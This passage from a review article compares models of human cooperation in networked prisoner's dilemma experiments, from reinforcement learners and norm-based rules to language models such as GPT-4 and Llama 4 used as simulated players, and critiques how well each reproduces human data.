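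This happens because earnings depend on how many neighbours cooperate. A cooperator with more cooperating neighbours earns more, is more satisfied and becomes more likely to cooperate again. A defector with more cooperating neighbours also earns more, but becomes more likely to keep defecting. If its probability of cooperating is already low, that probability has little room to fall, so it changes little with the number of cooperating neighbours.

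The table applies the update formula to a single probability of cooperating, using Madrid's payoffs, an aspiration of 1 cent per neighbour and the fastest possible learning (λ = 1). One learner starts at 50% and has just cooperated. The other starts at 10% and has just defected, as players with a low probability usually do. These starting values are illustrative and not fitted to data.

| Share of neighbours who cooperated | None | Half | All |
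|---|---|---|---|
| Learner at 50%, after cooperating | 44% | 64% | 83% |
| Madrid, second fixed part, after cooperating | 38% | 69% | 100% |
| Learner at 10%, after defecting | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| Madrid, second fixed part, after defecting | 15% | 10% | 5% |

The resemblance requires fast learning. With λ at 0.1, the first row would range only from 49% to 53%.

A network can affect cooperation even among players who learn by reinforcement. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, Ezaki and Masuda (2017) found that a learning model approximately explains why some fixed networks helped people cooperate and others did not, depending on the benefit-to-cost ratio and the number of neighbours. Cimini and Sánchez had argued that the network is irrelevant to learners because they do not look at each other.

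This is probably because fixed neighbours reinforce each other's cooperation. If two neighbours on a ring happen to cooperate in the same round, both are satisfied and become more likely to cooperate again. When neighbours are shuffled, each of the two then plays with someone else, who may defect. With many neighbours, one player's action hardly affects what any other player earns, so the reinforcement is weak.

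### Self-interest against a norm

The 2012 mean-field calculation had missed the slow decline of cooperation in Aragón. Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues (2016), in *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior*, reproduced it with players who have some memory and feel bound by a norm of cooperation. Each player has a drive D to cooperate, which fades at rate α and changes after every round by an amount ΔU:

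$$D(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,D(t) + \Delta U(t) \qquad\qquad p_C(t+1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta D(t+1)}}$$

With the payoffs used in Aragón,

$$\Delta U = -3x + h\,[\,(2a-1) + w_O\,x + w_I\,a\,x\,]$$

where a is 1 if the player has just cooperated and 0 otherwise, and x is again the share of cooperating neighbours. The −3x is self-interest, because cooperating with a cooperator earns 3 less than defecting would. The bracket is the norm, and h is its weight. Players feel more bound by the norm after following it, and also when more of their neighbours followed it. The last term adds to the neighbours' influence only after the player has cooperated, so this model assumes the moody pattern.

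The researchers then replaced the network with one average player because experiments had found no network effect. They estimated the model's four remaining parameters separately for the lattice and the heterogeneous network. The fitted model closely follows the decline in the pupils' cooperation from about 60% to about 35%, and comes near the fitted lines for individual decisions.

This agreement is weak evidence for the model. Its parameters were estimated from both the decline and the slopes and intercepts of the lines, so no result was left to test it on. Estimating the parameters on the lattice and then predicting the heterogeneous network would have been a better test. The model assumes that the network makes no difference, so it can't explain why the network made none. It also describes only one average player, so it can't reproduce how individuals' probabilities of cooperating were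 distributed, although Realpe-Gómez and colleagues say it does.

The parameters they estimated lie 3% from a critical point on the heterogeneous network and 11% from one on the lattice. Near a critical point, small changes can have large effects on cooperation. The researchers suggest that human groups may benefit from being near one because it makes them responsive to change. Two fitted games are slim evidence for this, which they partly acknowledge by calling it preliminary. They also mention that this kind of inference tends to produce parameters near critical points.

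### Players guided by feelings

Jung and Hoey (2017), in *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma*, used simulated players called BayesACT agents, which are based on affect control theory. In this sociological theory, people try to act in line with shared feelings about roles and actions. Surveys measure these feelings on three scales: how good, how powerful and how active something seems. In the default version, an agent regards itself and its opponent as some mixture of "friend" and "scrooge". Deflection is the degree to which an event violates expectations, as when a friend abandons another friend. The agent searches for the action that will earn most, but mainly explores actions that cause little deflection. The software can handle only one opponent, so it combines all the neighbours into one.

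Jung and Hoey ran games of 60 rounds with 169 agents on a lattice and two random networks, using three sets of payoffs. They compared the agents with imitators, who sometimes copied a random neighbour and otherwise copied the best-paid player around them. The criteria were five properties of human play from Grujić and colleagues' comparison of lattice experiments:

| Property of human play | BayesACT agents | Imitators |
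|---|---|---|
| The network makes no difference | No significant difference in 91% to 96% of rounds | No significant difference in 6% of rounds |
| Cooperation declines but stays above zero | Usually a change of less than 5% | Usually a collapse to zero or a rise |
| People who cooperate more earn less | In 74% to 100% of settings | In 30% of settings |
| Most people are moody conditional cooperators | Effect of own last action in 4% to 100% of settings, effect of neighbours in 22% to 44% | Both effects in all settings |
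| The others range from pure cooperators to pure defectors | In all settings for the best version | In 3% of settings |

The ranges are for two sets of feelings, the software's defaults and values from a survey of people who had played the game. Jung and Hoey count four successes for BayesACT and one for imitation.

Imitation reproduces only the moody pattern, which is the weakest of BayesACT's four results. The claim that BayesACT reproduced this pattern in two-thirds of cases rests on a version that often responded to its neighbours but hardly ever to its own last action. No version showed both effects in more than 44% of cases. The response to neighbours could also be tiny. In one example, agents cooperated 50.5% of the time when most of their neighbours had cooperated and 49.1% when most had defected, a difference that is statistically significant because there were about 200,000 choices.

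A much simpler population, in which each player cooperates with a fixed probability that differs between players, would do about as well on these criteria. The network would make no difference, players who cooperate more would earn less, and players would range from steady cooperators to steady defectors. As in Madrid, the lasting differences between players would also make their choices seem to depend on their own last action. This population would lack only the decline in cooperation over time and the response to neighbours, which BayesACT agents largely lack too.

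In their favour, Jung and Hoey did not adjust the agents' feelings to fit the network experiments. But cooperation ranged from under 30% to about 70% depending on the version and the payoffs, so the theory doesn't predict a particular level.

### Planning ahead and avoiding defectors

Dercole and colleagues modelled players who know only what has happened in their own interactions, and found that cooperation is easier on networks where each has fewer neighbours. This is a clear counterexample to the suggestion by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues that networks may not matter under any rule that ignores neighbours' earnings.

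The cooperators in this model temporarily stop playing with defectors. A cooperator estimates the chance that a defecting neighbour has reconsidered, which grows with time, and resumes play with that probability. If players reconsider in 5% of rounds, the chance of resuming play is 5% in the next round and about 10% in the one after. By the researchers' formula, the long-run share of rounds in which a cooperator and a permanent defector play each other, F, is then about 20%.

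When a player reconsiders, it assumes that its neighbours will not change. If m of its k neighbours cooperate and the cost of cooperating is 1, its long-run earnings per round are

$$\text{cooperating: } (b-1)\,m - F\,(k-m) \qquad\qquad \text{defecting: } F\,b\,m$$

A cooperator gains from each cooperating neighbour in every round and pays for each defector about once in five rounds. A defector can exploit each cooperator only about once in five rounds. The threshold given earlier, 1 + 0.26k, is the case of one cooperating neighbour. In general, cooperating pays more if

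$$\frac{b}{c} > 1 + \frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{F}{1-F}$$

With a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3 and one cooperating neighbour, a player with four neighbours expects a payoff of about 1.4 from cooperating and 0.6 from defecting. With eight neighbours, the four additional defectors occasionally exploit the player, so the expected payoff is 0.57 from cooperating and 0.61 from defecting, and the player defects. The network matters because each additional defecting neighbour lowers the expected payoff from cooperating, even if players don't copy each other.

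The result requires both planning and reciprocity. A player who looks only one round ahead always defects, as under the ordinary best-reply rule. If cooperators never avoid defectors, F is 1 and no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough. Longer horizons lower the required ratio, but real horizons in the model are two to five rounds because predictions that assume unchanging neighbours soon become unreliable.

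Hubs made only a moderate difference to cooperation in these simulations, and helped only if the first cooperators occupied them. This is closer to the result in Aragón than Santos and Pacheco's prediction. Cooperation could spread even when only 1% of players cooperated at the start. With the same start under a standard copying rule, it disappeared even at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5,000, except on scale-free networks where cooperators began at the hubs.

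The model does not reproduce the level of human cooperation. Above the upper threshold everyone ends up cooperating, and just below it most runs end with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. Dercole and colleagues were not trying to fit the model to any experiment, and they chose the planning rule without experimental evidence.

The closest later test of the model is Jia and colleagues' experiment with free players. Its benefit-to-cost ratio was above the model's long-horizon threshold of 2.0, and cooperation was high, as the model predicts. But players could not opt out of interacting, so their only alternative to cooperating was to defect, and the theory of repeated two-player games also fits the result.

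### Putting the measured response on new networks

Another approach is to calculate what people's responses imply for other networks without explaining where those responses come from. Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior*, did this with the response that Grujić and colleagues had measured in the first fixed part of the Madrid experiment. Their method starts with players who ignore one another and adds the neighbours' influence as a small correction. Without that influence, 28% of players would cooperate.

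Everyone in Madrid had eight neighbours, so the data can't show whether people react to the number of cooperating neighbours or to their share. Mittal and colleagues therefore make two predictions. If the share matters, cooperation is about 35% on every network. If the number matters, it is approximately

$$0.306 + 0.0059\,\langle k \rangle$$

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of neighbours. This gives 33% for four neighbours, 35% for eight and 42% for twenty.

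The Aragón experiment couldn't distinguish the two, because its networks averaged 4 and 3.2 neighbours, for which the predicted difference is half a percentage point. Comparing four neighbours with twenty would be more likely to distinguish them, because the predicted difference is about 9 points. The formula can't hold for much larger neighbourhoods, because the measured line reaches a cooperation probability of 1 at 19 cooperating neighbours. Both predictions are also too high for Madrid, where cooperation settled near 20%. One reason is that the coefficients come from the moody players and leave out the people who nearly always defected.

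Mittal and colleagues also examined what happens to imitation when most changes of action are random. Under the Fermi rule with weak selection, cooperators then outnumber defectors only if

$$\frac{R-P}{T-S} > \frac{\kappa+1}{\kappa-1}$$

where κ is the average of two figures: how many neighbours players have, and how many their neighbours have. In the gift form of the game the left side is (b − c)/(b + c), which is always below 1, while the right side is always above 1. No benefit-to-cost ratio is large enough, even on networks with hubs. People explore less than this limit assumes, but the result shows that adding realistic amounts of exploration to a copying rule can remove the effect the rule was supposed to explain.

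### Several rules for the same few experiments

The models differ in how much they explain. A model doesn't explain a feature that it assumes, so the table separates assumptions from results.

| Model | Moody pattern | Effect of the network | Source of the model's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody players who learn | assumption | none, as a result | chosen by the researchers |
| Learners with one probability | result | present or absent, as a result | comparison with published experiments |
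| Norm conformity | assumption | none, by assumption | fit to Aragón |
| BayesACT | partial result | none, as a result | default values or a survey |
| Planning and avoiding defectors | assumption, in simplified form | present, as a result | chosen by the researchers |
| Measured response | assumption | none or slight, depending on what people react to | measurements in Madrid |

Learners with a single probability explain the most with the fewest assumptions. *Explaining human cooperation through a dual mechanism of individual and social learning* (2025) presents a competing model that combines learning from one's own experience with learning from others. In that model, too, cooperation settles between the extremes, and moody conditional cooperation may arise without being assumed. Social learning in the model helps cooperation only when b/c exceeds k, so the model could also account for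 the ring experiments.

In *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017) used new experiments to compare explanations of this behavior. According to Realpe-Gómez and colleagues, 100 people played for 20 rounds in groups of four, which either stayed together or changed at random. Learning models that used no information about other people's choices fitted about as well as models that responded directly to those choices. The comparison was fairer than most, but the researchers still fitted the models to the data they were explaining. The result supports learning as a possible explanation but doesn't rule out that people respond directly to others' choices.

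The learning, norm and BayesACT models all came after the network experiments they are supposed to explain, so none of them forecast those experiments. The 2012 mean-field calculation, which took its coefficients from Madrid, came closer to being a real prediction for Aragón. Mittal and colleagues' formula for the number of neighbours is a forecast that an experiment could still refute.

More experiments of the same kind would do little to identify the rule, because a player's earnings in the standard game reveal how many neighbours cooperated. Randomly adding or subtracting a few cents after each round would break this link. People who learn from their earnings would then repeat actions that had been followed by good luck, while people who respond only to their neighbours' actions would not.

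Adding the same amount to all four payoffs would also test the models. The Fermi rule on a lattice and the norm model depend only on payoff differences, so their predictions would not change. Learners with a fixed aspiration would be satisfied with almost any result and stick to whatever they were doing. Learners whose aspirations adapt would do the same only until they got used to the higher earnings.

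## Language models as simulated players on the same networks

The simulated players described so far follow rules that researchers wrote. Since 2024, researchers have also tried using large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as players. In each round, the software sends the model a prompt for each player. This text explains the game or lists the last round's choices and earnings, and the model replies with a choice.

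A language model has no written update rule. Its replies depend on what it learned from its training text, and the same prompt can produce different replies. To find out how it responds to its neighbours, researchers must count its choices in each situation, as they do with people. They hope that a model trained on human writing has learned how people behave, so that they don't need to know the human decision rule beforehand, but every detail of the prompt may affect the result.

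### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the rings

Han, Battu and colleagues repeated the ring experiments with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024). *PLOS ONE* published the final version in 2025.

Groups of 8 simulated players had two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6, on either a fixed ring or a network with shuffled neighbours. Groups of 25 played on fixed rings with every combination of 2, 4 or 6 neighbours and ratios of 2, 4 or 6. Each condition had five runs. The prompt followed the instructions that people had received, but it included a request to pretend to be a human playing a prisoner's dilemma, which revealed the name of the game. It also gave the length as about 15 rounds, which the people had not known.

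Rand and colleagues found that, among people arranged in rings, fixed neighbours kept cooperation stable when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time regardless of the ratio or the number of neighbours, and its cooperation rate tended to alternate between higher and lower from one round to the next. GPT-4 cooperated more when its neighbours were shuffled than when they stayed the same, the opposite of what people did.

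Han and colleagues conclude that the models hardly respond to the payoffs or the network. This is fair for GPT-3.5 but too strong for GPT-4, which cooperated a great deal when it had two neighbours and the ratio was high, and much less as the number of neighbours grew. In a separate test, the researchers controlled the choices of a model's four neighbours. GPT-4 mostly cooperated while all four did, and almost stopped once three of them defected. It therefore responded to payoffs and neighbours in roughly the same direction as people, but keeping the same neighbours did not affect its cooperation the way it affects people's.

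Retaliation could explain this. Han and colleagues compare the models' play to tit-for-tat, in which one defection can set off a long series of others. Two fixed neighbours who answer defection with defection can keep defecting, while a player with new neighbours every round has nobody in particular to punish. The students in China who could treat each neighbour separately seem to have avoided this by forgiving often. Han and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4 forgives less.

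Both models are now far weaker than the best available, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Newer runs have mostly used small open-weight models, and they don't show how today's strongest models would play.

### Newer runs with small models

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, found the same weakness in a two-player game of 100 rounds. They compared five small models with people in an experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues (2022). The people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both treatments. Llama 3.1 and Phi Mini cooperated more with changing partners, with Phi Mini rising from 28% to 50%. Gemma cooperated less with changing partners, as people did, but only fell from 93% to 88%. The evidence is thin, because each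 model seems to have played one game per treatment. The opponent also had no memory in the treatment with changing partners, so the treatments differed in more than whether the partner changed.

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) had groups of eight simulated players make and cut links over 16 rounds. The benefit-to-cost ratio was 2, as in the rewiring experiments with people. When all eight players used the same model, Mistral always cooperated, while Phi 3 cooperated between 32% and 43% of the time. Gemma 3 ranged from 19% to 76% depending on the starting network.

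Fardnia and colleagues attribute the higher cooperation on one network to its random layout, but that network also started with the fewest links. In groups that mixed the four models, its players began with an average of 2.5 neighbours, compared with 3.5 and 6.25 on the other two networks. The number of links may matter more than their randomness, because Gemma 3 cooperated more when it started with fewer neighbours.

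Cooperation also depended on the wording of the prompt. It was 65% with a neutral prompt, 93% with an instruction to maximise society's wealth, and 89% with an instruction to maximise the player's own wealth. Players told to be selfish therefore cooperated more than players given no such instruction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these players stand in for people.

The network made a large difference in *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025). Qiu gave 50 copies of a small Llama model different Myers-Briggs personality types and let them choose a separate action for each neighbour. Cooperation was highest on a network where each agent had four neighbours, and it fell as random shortcuts replaced local links. On a scale-free network, changing only the hubs' personalities raised cooperation from 28% to 67%.

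The hubs were influential partly because they made one choice per link, and so made many of the choices themselves, and partly because the personality labels strongly affected cooperation. In two-player games, "feeling" types cooperated 76% of the time and "thinking" types 22%. These players also had more freedom than the pupils in Aragón.

### Llama 4 in place of 1,229 pupils

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared language models with people much more closely. They placed the models on the lattice and the heterogeneous network from the Aragón experiment, which Gracia-Lázaro had led, and kept the same payoffs and number of rounds. In the shuffled controls, they also used the original sequence of neighbours. They compared the models with the pupils' individual choices as well as the averages.

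The prompt reproduced much of the pupils' tutorial, including the rescaling of neighbours' earnings. It called the two actions green and brown, instructed the model to maximise its own earnings, and described the model's neighbours as human. After each round, the model received its own and its neighbours' choices and earnings. The prompt for later rounds did not repeat the payoff table, so unless the software kept the first prompt in the model's context, the model had to infer the payoffs from the results.

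Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first ran nine open-weight models on the lattice. Cooperation varied widely between the models, and Qwen3 was the most cooperative. Meta's Llama 4 came closest to the pupils' average curve, so the researchers used it for most of the remaining tests.

Llama 4 reproduced the pupils' early fall in cooperation and the levelling off that followed. It cooperated at similar rates on the two networks, 29.1% on the lattice and 31.4% on the heterogeneous one. The pupils' average rates over the same rounds were also similar to each other, but 8 to 9 percentage points higher, at 36.8% and 40.5%. Average curves from twenty runs on each network were about as far from the pupils' as the first run was, so the result did not depend on a single run. Neither telling the model that it was a high-school student, a man or a woman nor varying the randomness of its replies changed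 the results much.

The simulation matches the pupils less well in the shuffled controls. The pupils cooperated about 8 points less in the control than in the fixed part on both networks. Llama 4 cooperated 5 points less on the lattice but 5 points more on the heterogeneous network. Even on the lattice, the drop probably has a different cause, because the pupils came to the control with experience of the fixed part, while the simulated players saw only the previous round.

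### Players who are too much alike

The averages don't show the large differences in how individuals played. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of players' cooperation rates. The third row shows the spread that chance alone would produce if every player cooperated with the same fixed probability in all 51 rounds. The last two rows are approximations derived from the averages and from how often players repeated their last action.

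| | Pupils, lattice | Llama 4, lattice | Pupils, heterogeneous | Llama 4, heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cooperation | 36.8% | 29.1% | 40.5% | 31.4% |
| Spread between players | 0.170 | 0.069 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Spread expected from chance | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Cooperation after cooperating | 51% | 28% | 53% | 37% |
| Cooperation after defecting | 28% | 30% | 32% | 29% |

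On the lattice, the simulated players differed from one another barely more than identical players would by chance, as you would expect when they were all the same model with nearly the same prompt. When the analysis was repeated with Qwen3, the players also varied too little.

The spread on the heterogeneous network is close to the human one, but perhaps for the wrong reason. The prompt there told each player how many neighbours it had, from 2 to 16, so the players no longer all received the same text. The simulated players may differ because Llama 4 cooperates more or less depending on that number, which the pupils did not clearly do.

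Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared the full distribution of the simulated players' cooperation rates with the pupils'. They ranked the simulated players and the pupils by how often they cooperated, paired those with the same rank, and averaged the differences. On the lattice, the average difference was 0.101 for Llama 4 and 0.085 for a baseline of identical players who cooperated at random with the pupils' average probability. The baseline was also closer to the pupils than Llama 4 was on the heterogeneous network and in the lattice control, but not in the heterogeneous control. The baseline involves no decision-making, though it has the advantage of starting from the correct average.

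Pupils on the lattice differed more than chance variation around a common average would produce. Their spread was 0.170, and chance would give 0.068. The researchers nevertheless conclude that such variation largely explains the differences between pupils, because one of their mixed simulations, which included random players, came about as close to the pupils as the lattice baseline did. That result only means that both simulations miss the pupils by a similar amount.

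The response to neighbours differs even more. A pupil's last action strongly influenced the next one, as in the moody pattern. Llama 4's last action had almost no effect on average on the lattice, and on the heterogeneous network the effect was less than half the size of the human one.

Like the pupils, Llama 4 responded to the share of neighbours who had cooperated, but its response was often steeper and did not follow a straight line. On the lattice, after defecting, it was more likely to return to cooperation when more neighbours had cooperated, whereas the pupils were less likely to. Across different shares of cooperating neighbours, the average error in its probability of cooperating was 39 percentage points after cooperation and 22 after defection on the lattice, and 32 and 15 points on the heterogeneous network. The model's curves hardly changed over the twenty runs, so the mismatch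 is stable for this model with this prompt.

### What random players add

Some pupils may have played without any strategy, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced 20% of the simulated players with ones that chose each action half the time. On the lattice, the root-mean-square error in the response after cooperation fell from 0.40 to 0.26. The distance between the simulated and pupils' distributions of individual cooperation rates also fell, from 0.101 to 0.081, but it rose slightly on the heterogeneous network. Adding these players did not correct the slope after defection.

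Pupils who had just cooperated did so again about half the time, whatever their neighbours did, as a coin-tosser would. The simulation's error on this measure therefore kept falling as the researchers added coin-tossers, reaching 0.04 when they made up 90% of the players. The average cooperation curve fitted best with 60% coin-tossers, and the distribution of individual rates with 50%. Since the best-fitting populations were at least half coin-tossers, the improvement is not evidence that Llama 4 is nearly right and only lacks some noise.

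The researchers call the 20% illustrative, not a correction that makes the model human. They chose it partly because round-to-round changes in cooperation then matched those in the human data better, with a correlation of 0.47 instead of 0.28. This criterion is doubtful because, apart from the early decline, many of these small changes in a single human session are probably due to chance, and no simulation should be able to reproduce them.

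### Choosing the model on the data it is tested on

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose Llama 4 from nine models because it best fitted the lattice data, then reported its fit to the same data. A model chosen this way will usually fit new data less well. They did not use the heterogeneous network or the controls to choose the model, but the heterogeneous network is a weak test of the level and decline of cooperation. The pupils' curves on the two networks were almost the same, so any model that fits one curve and ignores the network will also fit the other.

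The similarity between the networks is stronger evidence because the researchers did not select for it. The failures are also stronger evidence, because the simulation got individual behaviour wrong even with the advantage of using the best-fitting model. The check with Qwen3 makes it less likely that the narrow spread is peculiar to Llama 4, but nobody checked the successes against a human experiment that had not been used to choose the model.

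The 2012 mean-field equations, a simpler forecast, predicted the average level of cooperation at least as well as Llama 4 did. With the Madrid coefficients, which lead to 34% cooperation, the equations average about 35% over the same 51 rounds. That is closer to the pupils' 36.8% than Llama 4's 29.1%, although another set of coefficients from the same paper gives a lower level.

Researchers also choose the prompt. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues note that telling the model its neighbours were human changed its behaviour substantially. If they adopted this wording after seeing its effect, they fitted both the model and the prompt to the data.

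Llama 4's training data may also have included accounts of the experiment. The results appeared in a well-known journal in 2012, long before the model was trained, and many later articles repeated the main findings. The researchers replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with colours to make the game harder to recognise, but the prompt kept the original payoffs and much of the tutorial. A model trained on the published results might reproduce the decline in cooperation to a low level on both networks but not the way individual pupils responded to their neighbours, and this is what Llama 4 did.

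That does not prove that the model had memorised anything. The nine models behaved very differently even though they were probably all trained on much of the same public text, and a player that sees only a few neighbours cannot easily steer the whole population to a memorised average. Changing the payoffs would make the game harder to recognise but would leave no human data for comparison. The cleanest test would use an experiment run after the model's training ended.

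### A closer match in two-player games

Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) got a more optimistic result in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments in game theory*. They simulated a 2014 experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played two-player games. R was always 10 points and P always 5, while T ranged from 5 to 15 and S from 0 to 10, giving 121 different games. Players made one choice per game and learned nothing about the other player beforehand.

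Three small models played each of the 121 games 20 times. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 came closest to people, with a correlation of 0.89 between its cooperation rates and theirs. The correlation was 0.78 for the Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard prediction, which assumes that all players respond optimally to one another. Llama's typical error was still about 18 percentage points per game, and it cooperated 40% of the time on average, compared with 48% for people. Qwen 2.5 was much closer to the Nash equilibrium than to people, which suggests that a model that reasons better about a game is not necessarily a better substitute for a human player.

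Llama produced this result only after extensive changes to the setup. When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked it for a one-word answer, its choices looked almost random. They rewrote the instructions repeatedly, told the model to compare the payoffs step by step, and used Qwen to reject answers with faulty logic. They chose the final versions by how often the models cooperated in games where cooperation was the only sensible choice. This is better than tuning directly to the human data, but people also cooperate a lot in those games. They then singled out Llama as the most humanlike of the three models, so the selection problem arises here too.

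The "predict" in the title refers to 320 further games with values of S and T that the festival visitors had not played. Cera Palatsi and colleagues publicly registered their design for testing these predictions before anyone had tried the games on people. That rules out adjusting the predictions afterwards, but nobody will know whether they are right until people play the games. The researchers also argue that a model cannot have memorised games nobody has played, but this applies only to the new games. The 0.89 comes from the old ones, whose results appeared in 2016. Their other argument is that models trained on similar text behaved differently, which makes simple recall less likely but does not rule it out.

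Even correct predictions for these games may not carry over to networks. Only 25 of the 121 games are Prisoner's Dilemmas, and in many of the others cooperation is in a player's own interest. A high correlation therefore mostly shows that Llama distinguishes games whose payoffs encourage cooperation from those whose payoffs don't. In the network experiments, the payoffs usually stay the same for dozens of rounds while the neighbours' behaviour changes. One-shot games don't measure how a player responds to those changes. An error in one such game also cannot affect the next, whereas on a network neighbours react to each choice, so an error can affect later rounds.

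The same Llama 3.1 model has played repeated games, but it matched human behavior less well in them. Gao and Raffo found that, unlike people, it cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested it and eight other models on the lattice, where Llama 4 matched human behavior better.

Some of this difference may come from how researchers asked for the answer. Han and colleagues and Gao and Raffo asked for a single letter, a format that made Llama look random in the two-player games. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also asked for reasons, but had the model give its choice first. A language model writes in order, so reasons given after the choice cannot influence that choice. Rerunning the Aragón simulation with the reasons first would show how much of the mismatch with people comes from the answer format rather than the model.
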